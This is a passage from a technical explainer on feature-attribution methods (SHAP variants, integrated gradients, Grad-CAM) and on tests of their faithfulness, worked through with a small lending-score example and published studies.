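| Late payment | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Heavy use | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Letter | **0.45** | **0.70** |
| Late payment, heavy use | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Late payment, letter | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Heavy use, letter | **0.55** | **0.90** |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the correlations kept, the late payment adds 0.25 in the two orders where it comes first. It adds 0.35 in the one order where it follows heavy use and precedes the letter. In the other three orders it adds nothing, because it follows the letter, which already implies a late payment. Heavy use adds 0.10 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.20 in the other four.

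late payment: (2 × 0.25 + 0.35) / 6 ≈ 0.142

heavy use: (2 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.20) / 6 ≈ 0.167

The letter has the same role in the calculation as the late payment, so it also gets 0.142. The total is still 0.45, but nearly a third of it now goes to an input the model doesn't use, and heavy use now gets a larger share than the late payment.

Both sets of numbers are correct. The interventional version shows which inputs the model used to move from the average score to this one. The conditional version shows how much each fact would change the score that an outsider expects, and an outsider who learns of the letter should expect a higher score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the first aim being true to the model and the second being true to the data, and argues that the choice between them depends on the application.

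They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years, without using body mass index as an input. The conditional version still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, because it correlates with inputs the model did use, such as waist size. This can happen even when the correlation is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that returns its first input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ignores a second input that usually matches the first. If the two match 90% of the time and both are 1, the conditional version assigns the unused input (0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.2 of the 0.5 by which the output exceeds its average.

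The interventional version fits a notice to a rejected applicant better, because the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and the model does not use the letter. Chen and colleagues also tested the two versions on a logistic regression for loan defaults. They set each applicant's inputs to the average one by one, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because an input's interventional value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the researchers set that input to the average.

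The conditional version did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes the model did not use. The conditional version can also help a regulator. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that crediting an input with no direct effect can reveal that a model relies on a proxy for it. In redlining, for example, a lender uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

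The main weakness of the interventional version is that it depends on how the model treats applicants who don't exist. Suppose training had produced a slightly different model:

s = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.4ab + 0.2(c − a)

The extra term is zero for every real applicant, so no test on real data could distinguish the two models. The interventional values for the new model are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, so the letter now has a nonzero value. This is accurate, because the new model uses the letter, but it reflects behaviour that was never checked in training. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows the same effect for two correlated inputs, where many of the cases the tool evaluates lie far from any training data and the model must extrapolate.

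The conditional version gives the same values for both models, since it uses only real combinations of inputs. But besides crediting unused inputs, it needs a second model to estimate how every set of inputs predicts the others, and that model may be wrong. Even for linear models with normally distributed inputs, the exact calculation that Chen and colleagues derived takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though they can do most of it once and reuse it for every case.

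Users can't tell from a method's name which version a tool computes. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then suggest assuming that the inputs are independent to simplify the calculation, which in effect breaks their correlations. A user who reads the definition would expect the letter to get 0.142, but common software would usually give it 0. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask researchers to report which version and which reference they used, as part of a ten-item checklist.

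#### What SHAP costs

Calculating exact Shapley values requires v for every set of inputs. With 30 inputs, there are over a billion sets, and calculating v for each may require averaging over many reference rows. SHAP tools avoid this computation in several ways.

The tool adds the inputs in a few hundred or thousand random orders and averages the results. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders.

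**Kernel SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure returns Shapley values if it drops the limit on the number of inputs and uses a different weight:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of inputs that variant z keeps, and C(M, k) is the number of variants that keep k inputs. The weight is infinite for the two variants that keep no inputs or all of them, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. In the example, the other six variants each get a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, as before. With 30 inputs, a variant that keeps one input gets a weight of 1/30, and one that keeps 15 gets less than a billionth. The variants that keep almost none or almost all of the inputs are therefore the most useful individually.

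For tree models such as XGBoost, TreeSHAP can follow all the feature sets through each tree at once. According to Sarpong and Commey, the number of steps grows with T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and depth 5, this is about 400,000 steps, so a lender using XGBoost can get exact values almost immediately. TreeSHAP has two versions, which give different results when inputs are correlated. One uses a reference dataset, and the other uses the proportions of training cases that went down each branch.

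Computation time is mainly a problem for models not made of trees. *Adalina* (2026) gives an upper limit on the number of predictions that a version of Kernel SHAP needs. This limit grows with M log M / ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error can take four times as many predictions.

Newer estimators are more accurate with the same number of predictions. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) trains XGBoost to predict the black box's score from which inputs are present. The method computes this surrogate's Shapley values efficiently, then corrects them using the surrogate's errors on sets of inputs it wasn't trained on. A poor surrogate makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it. Across eight datasets, the error was up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. With very few predictions, however,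 Kernel SHAP was more accurate because XGBoost had too little training data.

Most estimators decide in advance which sets of features to try. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose the next ones. It keeps a running estimate of every untried set's score and of its uncertainty, and picks the set that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. It tests each set together with its complement, because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two scores in each such pair. An earlier adaptive method could take hours or days to choose sets, and ShapleyOG cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. Given the same total time, it beats the non-adaptive methods if a single prediction takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand predictions are enough, so it would suit a slow neural network better than XGBoost.

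These methods estimate the chosen Shapley values more precisely, but the lender can't use them to decide whether 0 or 0.142 is the right number for the letter.

An applicant or a regulator often cannot query the model. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained a tabular foundation model to estimate Shapley values from only a table of inputs and predictions. They trained it on artificial datasets, fitting a small neural network to each and calculating that network's Shapley values. On new data, the estimates were about as accurate as those of methods given between 2 and 10 real SHAP explanations. They acknowledge that such a tool can't recover the values of one particular model. In the lending example, the table would be identical whether the model used the late payment or the letter. An outsider could use the estimates as grounds to question the lender, but the lender could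 not base a refusal notice on them.

### Integrated gradients

A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs if each pixel counts as one, so adding them one at a time in a single order would take 10,000 predictions. Neural networks allow a quicker method, because one backward pass gives the input gradients for all the pixels.

The gradient at the case itself can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, therefore collects gradients all the way from a reference x′ to the case x:

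IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + t(x − x′) dt

The user chooses a reference and moves from it to the case in small, equal steps along a straight line. For each input, the user averages the gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by how far that input moved.

In the lending example with the all-zero reference, all three inputs equal t at each point on the line. The gradient is 0.3 + 0.4t for the late payment, 0.4t for heavy use and 0 for the letter. The average of t between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so

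late payment: 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5

heavy use: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

and the letter again gets 0. These equal the Shapley values for the same reference. If the user repeats the calculation for each of the four reference applicants and averages the results, a variant called expected gradients, the outcome is 0.30, 0.15 and 0, as in the reference table.

The contributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. In the example, using 20 steps and taking the gradient at the end of each gives contributions of 0.51 and 0.21. These sum to 0.72 instead of 0.7, an error of about 3%. The user can always check the total this way and take more steps if it is too far off.

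Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes disagree. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and its output at (1, 3) is explained relative to a reference of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one along the whole straight line between these points. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

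The main failure of integrated gradients resembles that of interventional Shapley values, because the line passes through inputs that never occur. With yes-or-no items, nearly every point on the line is such an input, since each item can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the network computed 0.4a²b instead of 0.4ab. The two are identical when a is 0 or 1, so every possible applicant's score and Shapley values would stay the same, but the integrated gradients would change from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.57 and 0.13. The method also doesn't work for XGBoost, whose output changes in jumps and has a gradient of zero between them.

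The choice of reference matters here too. For images, the usual reference is a black picture, in which the network should recognise nothing. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that is black in the photograph gets a contribution of zero, even if the network recognised the object by its dark parts. Sarpong and Commey report that switching from a zero reference to an average one can reverse the sign of most contributions. A blurred copy of the photograph is another option.

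Developers can still learn from results that depend on the reference. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical contributions. They traced this to a design flaw that kept the network from using information about the neighbours.

### Heat maps for images

If the three inputs were patches of a photograph, the user could colour each patch by its contribution, making the first brightest, the second fainter and the third grey. LIME produces these heat maps by scoring patches, while integrated gradients scores individual pixels.

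Grad-CAM, another common method, works from inside an image network. Sarpong and Commey describe how it uses the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a set of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly some pattern is present at each position. For a class such as "dog", Grad-CAM calculates how a slight change at each position of a grid would affect the class score, and averages these gradients into one weight per grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the photograph:

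heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where Aᵏ is feature map k and αₖ is its average gradient. This takes a single forward and backward pass, so it costs far less than thousands of LIME variants.

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can hide what the network used. Suppose a grid has two positions with values 3 and 0, and the class score has a gradient of +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The average gradient is 0, so the grid contributes nothing to the heat map, although its first position added 3 to the score. A later variant, HiResCAM, includes that 3 because it multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding the grids together. Grad-CAM's values also don't sum to the prediction, and its heat maps are only as detailed as the grid.

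Even an accurate heat map shows only which area of an image influenced the network's output, without identifying the feature responsible. If the bright area on an X-ray covers both a bone spur and a printed marker beside it, the doctor can't tell from the map which of the two affected the output.

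## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers have no record of a model's true reasons, so they test whether an explanation behaves as a faithful one would. For example, a faithful heat map should change when the network changes, and removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest should usually lower the model's score.

### Scrambling the model

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a neural network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that the detector's output looks strikingly like some popular heat maps. Someone who judges heat maps by eye could therefore mistake an outline for an explanation. The paper proposes a three-step test.

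1. Calculate the heat map for a photograph using the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until nothing learned remains.
3. After each layer, calculate the heat map again and measure how similar it is to the original.

If the map stays the same throughout, it can't depend on what the network learned. In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heat map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

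The maps from plain input gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers scrambled. Its maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps, which makes them more plausible, but they seemed not to be faithful.

Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on whether the tester compares signed contributions or only their sizes. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several layers of the model had been scrambled, but the signs of the contributions became random almost at once. The outline survives because, with a black reference, black background pixels get zero whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*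 that multiplying gradients by the input makes maps look alike across different weights. They also found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

Other choices of similarity measure matter just as much. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a heat map built into an image network kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, which suggests a clear failure, but the brightest 10% of patches before and after overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the brightest patch in the first is the dimmest in the second. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network to test a method called SplitLRP. The similarity was about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures,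 but between 0.45 and 0.56 on a third.

*GeoXplain* (2026) reported a clearer result from applying the test to Aurora, a large weather-forecasting model. After full randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and two other methods collapsed to nearly constant fields, so the original maps had depended on what Aurora learned.

#### Disputes about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a saliency method can fail a sanity check because of the task. For example, an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should respond to it, and an untrained one may well do so too. Faithful maps of the two networks could therefore look the same.

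To test whether heat maps depend on the model, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed this version of the test. They accept that a heat map should depend on the model, but doubt that this requirement is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

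*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. One is that random noise gets an excellent score. SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, includes a factor for how strongly two images vary together. Two independent noise patterns don't vary together, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as a pass. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

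Their other objection is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. In a network g(φ(x)), φ is the lower part and g the upper part. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, the network's output does not depend on it, whatever random weights g receives. A faithful map must therefore be dark there both before and after scrambling, which makes the two maps more similar. Many image networks also have connections that carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in such a network, the scores for its 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should not change much either.

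They also compared this ranking of methods with one from a removal test, in which they covered patches of a photograph with a blurred copy and tracked the class score. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result.

A method that gives the same map for any network on any task is useless as an explanation, and a tester can detect it with this test by trying several tasks and measures. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a method is faithful, because noise also passes.

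### Removing the important inputs

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour more directly. In a deletion test, the tester ranks the pixels by their attributions, replaces the top-ranked ones step by step with black or an average colour, and records the class score. The faster the score falls, the better the explanation. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels, so a faster rise is better.

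The weakness is that a photograph with many pixels blacked out is unlike the training data. The score may fall because the network handles such images badly, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way was right 63.53% of the time, so the altered images still contained most of the information, which the original network had been unable to use.

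Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Calculate an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with other shares, from 10% to 90%.

Lower accuracy is better here because it suggests that the explanation found the pixels that carried the information. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all the useless inputs, 75% of the total, and started removing the informative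 ones.

On real images, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels or an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps for several noisy copies of an image, did far better than random. The procedure takes a lot of computation. Comparing 18 methods on three collections of images required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

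#### Why retraining creates new problems

ROAR tests a new model, which may use different inputs from the model being explained. In the lending example from the previous section, everyone who pays late gets a reminder letter, and the lender's model uses the late payment but not the letter. A faithful explanation ranks the late payment first. If a tester removes the late payment and retrains, the new model can use the letter instead and make the same predictions. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of the information is gone, which is one reason they test removing several different shares of the inputs.

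*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves with a small example that the opposite error is also possible. Suppose the label always equals the first of two coin flips. Some explanations point to the first flip and others to the second, depending on which the model is supposed to rely on. Replacing them all with "the first flip" removes all their information about the model. The altered explanations still get the best possible ROAR score, because the label can't be predicted from the second flip alone. ROAR can therefore favour inputs that are informative about the label, whether or not the model uses them.

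The same thing happens with photographs. Song and colleagues blurred existing heat maps and compared them with the originals across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Blurring uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it can't add information about the model. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 76. ROAD, a later version of the test, was no more resistant, and its scores improved in 76 and 78 comparisons.

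The probable cause is the shape of the removed area. A network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't recover a whole region. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph without using the model to choose which half. A retrained network was still right 71% of the time when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% of the time when they formed a single random rectangle. This makes Hooker and colleagues' ranking harder to interpret. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects while the other methods remove scattered pixels, so some of those two methods' large advantage may come from the shape of their maps.

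A third problem puts good explanations at a disadvantage. If the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, the retrained network can detect the bird from the shape of the hole.

#### Training once on random gaps

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) try to avoid these problems by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of each input. They then test an explanation by removing a random selection of the parts it ranks highest, never exceeding that share, so the altered inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning. Because the gaps in the fine-tuning data don't depend on any explanation, they can't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explanation method.

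They also evaluated the tests themselves by taking an explanation from an established method and mixing in increasing amounts of random noise, from none to 100%. More noise should make an explanation worse, so the correct ranking of the versions is known. The table shows how well each test recovered that ranking when it removed the top-ranked pixels first. A score of 1 means the correct order, and −1 means the exact reverse.

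| Explanation and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. A developer who relied on it would have chosen pure noise over Grad-CAM. However, all three tests ranked the versions correctly when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels. On a dataset of film-review sentences, plain removal ranked the versions correctly whether it removed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked parts of the input, so unnatural inputs are a more serious problem on some datasets than on others.

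These results favour F-Fidelity, but they depend on the original explanation being faithful. If it wasn't, adding noise might not make it worse. The fine-tuned copy is also a slightly different model from the one the developer wants to explain.

Many current comparisons still use plain removal but try to make the choice of replacement less arbitrary. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains a network to rank the regions of an image by importance, averages its deletion and insertion scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. On these scores, the network is competitive with methods that search for the best explanation of each image separately. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one kind of replacement, but the model being explained may handle all three badly if it was trained on ordinary photographs.

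### Models with known contributions

The most direct test is to apply an explanation tool to a model whose exact feature contributions are already known, such as an EBM. The heart-disease study mentioned earlier, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026), used this test to compare TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME with an EBM's own importances.

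This kind of test can reveal faults. In the lending example, it would show that the conditional version of SHAP gives the unused letter a share of the score. It also measures how much error comes from using too few samples. The test doesn't require running a network on damaged photographs or retraining a model.

But the answer is clearest for models that are easy to explain. Suppose the score is

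s = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b

and an applicant has both items. Relative to someone with neither, LIME without a limit on the number of inputs, Shapley values and integrated gradients all return 0.2 and 0.3. So does removing each item by itself. A tool could pass this test and still be a poor choice for a model with interactions.

If the score also includes a joint term, Shapley values differ from the effects of removing each item alone, as they did in the lending example. The formula contains no rule for dividing the joint term, so the tester can't use it to decide between these answers. The tester has to choose a rule, and the choice favours one of the tools.

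Comparing importances across a whole dataset can also hide errors about individuals. Suppose an input adds 0.4 to one applicant's score and nothing to another's, but a tool swaps the two contributions. The input's average importance is still correct, but both applicants get a false explanation. A lender that writes refusal notices would have to check the contributions case by case.

Some image benchmarks score an explanation against areas that people have marked as correct, such as the outline of the object. Zheng and colleagues point out that these areas reflect how people understand the image, which may not be how the model classifies it. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heat map highlights the water and gets a lower score, so such a benchmark is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

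### Three formulas

Researchers often express faithfulness as a single number. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output that needs explaining. For an explanation that names a set R of important inputs, two common measures are

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency score, meaning that the inputs it names almost reproduce the model's original score by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the model's score falls without them. Both measures appeared in a 2020 benchmark for language tasks, where the inputs were words.

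Infidelity applies to explanations that give each input a number. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

infidelity = E[ ( Σ Iⱼφⱼ − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a random change to the inputs, Iⱼ is the amount subtracted from input j, and φⱼ is the number the explanation assigns to input j. The sum is the change in score that the explanation predicts, and the expression after it is the actual change. A lower value means a more faithful explanation. With yes-or-no inputs, the predicted change is the total of the φⱼ values for the inputs the tester removes.

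#### An example in which they disagree

Suppose an applicant has a late payment (x₁), heavy credit use (x₂) and several recent credit inquiries (x₃). The model's score is 0.8 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.1 if x₃ is present. With all three, the applicant scores 0.9. If an explanation may name only one input, the results for x₁ and x₃ are:

| Explanation | Score with only this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this input | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
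|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {x₃} | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give different rankings here, though both are calculated correctly. The late payment ranks higher on sufficiency because it is almost enough to produce the whole score, but the inquiries rank higher on comprehensiveness because removing the late payment changes nothing as long as the applicant still uses credit heavily.

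The two measures still give different rankings when a second input is allowed. {x₁, x₃} has the better sufficiency score (0 versus 0.1), but {x₁, x₂} has the better comprehensiveness score (0.8 versus 0.1) because removing both faults removes the whole penalty.

Infidelity can even give conflicting results when comparing two attributions for the same applicant. One attribution gives each input the effect of removing it alone, which is 0, 0 and 0.1. The other gives the Shapley values, which are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1.

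| Inputs that the tester removes | Infidelity of removal effects | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 0.107 |
| All three together | 0.64 | 0 |

If the tester removes one input at a time, the removal effects predict each change in the output exactly, because they are defined as those changes. If the tester removes all three inputs at once, the output changes by 0.9. The Shapley values predict exactly that change, while the removal effects predict 0.1.

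Yeh and colleagues prove that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the tester changes the inputs. If the tester makes tiny changes to one input at a time, the plain gradient is optimal. If the tester sets one input at a time to zero, the effects of removing each input are optimal. If the tester removes sets of inputs with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses, Shapley values are optimal. A developer who reports that SHAP has the lowest infidelity may therefore have tested it only on the changes for which it is optimal. Similarly, some tests check whether the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference score, and Sarpong and Commey note that methods that guarantee this total pass trivially.

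Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity is desirable because two nearly identical applicants should usually get similar reasons. But it can't show that an explanation is faithful, because giving every applicant the same explanation would produce the lowest possible sensitivity.

### Why no single test can settle the matter

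Shanklin and colleagues ask whether such disagreements arise only because the tests are badly designed. They construct a model with four inputs in which adding an input never lowers the score, so strange behaviour by the model can't be the cause. The results below are for three explanations of the same prediction, each of which gives numbers to all four inputs. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only each explanation's top two inputs.

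| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best according to one measure. A developer who chooses the measure therefore also chooses the winner.

To find out what the measures disagree about, Shanklin and colleagues split each one into three parts: the comparisons it makes between the original input and altered ones, how it judges the model's response to each comparison, and how it combines these judgements into one number. They show that eight published measures fit this form exactly, in the sense that the rewritten version ranks all explanations as the original does. Five of the eight are:

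| Measure | Comparisons | How it judges each one | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the inputs | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of inputs replaced by reference values | Pairs the actual fall in score with the predicted one | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named inputs removed | Fall in score, larger is better | Only one comparison |
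| Sufficiency | All other inputs removed | Fall in score, smaller is better | Only one comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked inputs restored step by step | Score after each step, higher is better | Weighted average |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both measure how well attributions predict changes in the model's score, but the correlation does not depend on the attributions' scale. If every attribution is ten times too large, infidelity is usually very poor, while the correlation stays the same.

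#### What a reader takes the explanation to mean

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why the measures might differ. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They might be measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error, in which case better measurement would make the results agree more closely. Or they might agree in general that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but disagree about what exactly it should be accurate about.

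They argue for this last possibility. All eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ even when both are calculated perfectly, so error doesn't explain the disagreement. But a list of important inputs is ambiguous. A reader could take "late payment" to mean that the score depends on the late payment, or that the late payment is enough to produce it. In the example with three faults, only the second reading is nearly true. Someone has to decide which reading applies before an explanation can be accurate or inaccurate.

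They argue that the choice of measure has to depend on the intended use. An applicant who can correct only one entry and wants the score to fall needs to know about the inquiries, so comprehensiveness is the relevant measure. An auditor who wants to know whether the late payment alone would have produced a high score needs sufficiency. Neither person would learn anything useful from an average of the two measures.

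This seems right, but the intended use may not settle every choice. When Shanklin and colleagues applied their analysis to US credit notices, they found good reasons to choose one kind of reference applicant but no decisive reason to choose one way of treating joint effects. A company that is allowed to choose its measure by intended use could also describe that use in a way that favors its preferred tool. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the measure together with the reasons for choosing it, which at least lets outsiders object. It would be safer still to choose the measure before seeing the results.

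Their analysis covers only tests that keep the model fixed, so it leaves out ROAR. It also can't make a measure reliable when the data are bad. Even if comprehensiveness is clearly the right measure for a photograph, the network's output may be meaningless when part of the image is blacked out.

Some uses of an explanation suggest how to test it. For example, developers can change how a language model behaves by strengthening or weakening features inside it, which are patterns of activity that researchers can separate and label. An attribution used to choose those features should predict what happens when someone changes them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this by changing 116 features and measuring the effects. The correlation between SHAP's importance scores and the size of the effects was only 0.26 in a linear version of the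 test and 0.28 in a version with a small neural network. Integrated gradients did equally well. Neither method reliably predicted the direction of the effect. In the linear version, their correlation with the direction was −0.05, while the weights of a simple linear classifier reached 0.41. SHAP would therefore give developers only weak guidance on which features matter and almost none on whether to strengthen or weaken them.

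## Why explanations of one model can disagree, and whether that defeats them

A developer who runs several tools on the same prediction often gets different lists of important inputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers weren't comparable and didn't expect them to match, but they did object when the top inputs, their order or their signs differed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

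### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. They measured, among other things, the share of top inputs that two explanations had in common and the share that also had the same rank in both.

For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked high, the other tended to rank low. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 inputs. It was severe for a model that sorted news sentences by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

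On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top inputs when both scored the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. Agreement therefore seems to depend on the size of the image regions being scored as well as on the method.

The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. For each pair of methods, they had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings matched best, yet 68% of the answers said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. People relied on Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and on gradient times input in 7%. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper, and that an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition favors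 plausible explanations, which can still be unfaithful to the model.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure of faithfulness. Even those two could have favored a different explanation if they had used a different measure.

### Why disagreement does not show that an explanation is false

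Suppose a lender's model is a sum in which each late payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default and each recent credit inquiry adds 0.1. An applicant has one late payment and eight inquiries.

| Method | Late payments | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or SmoothGrad | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input, or integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.8 |

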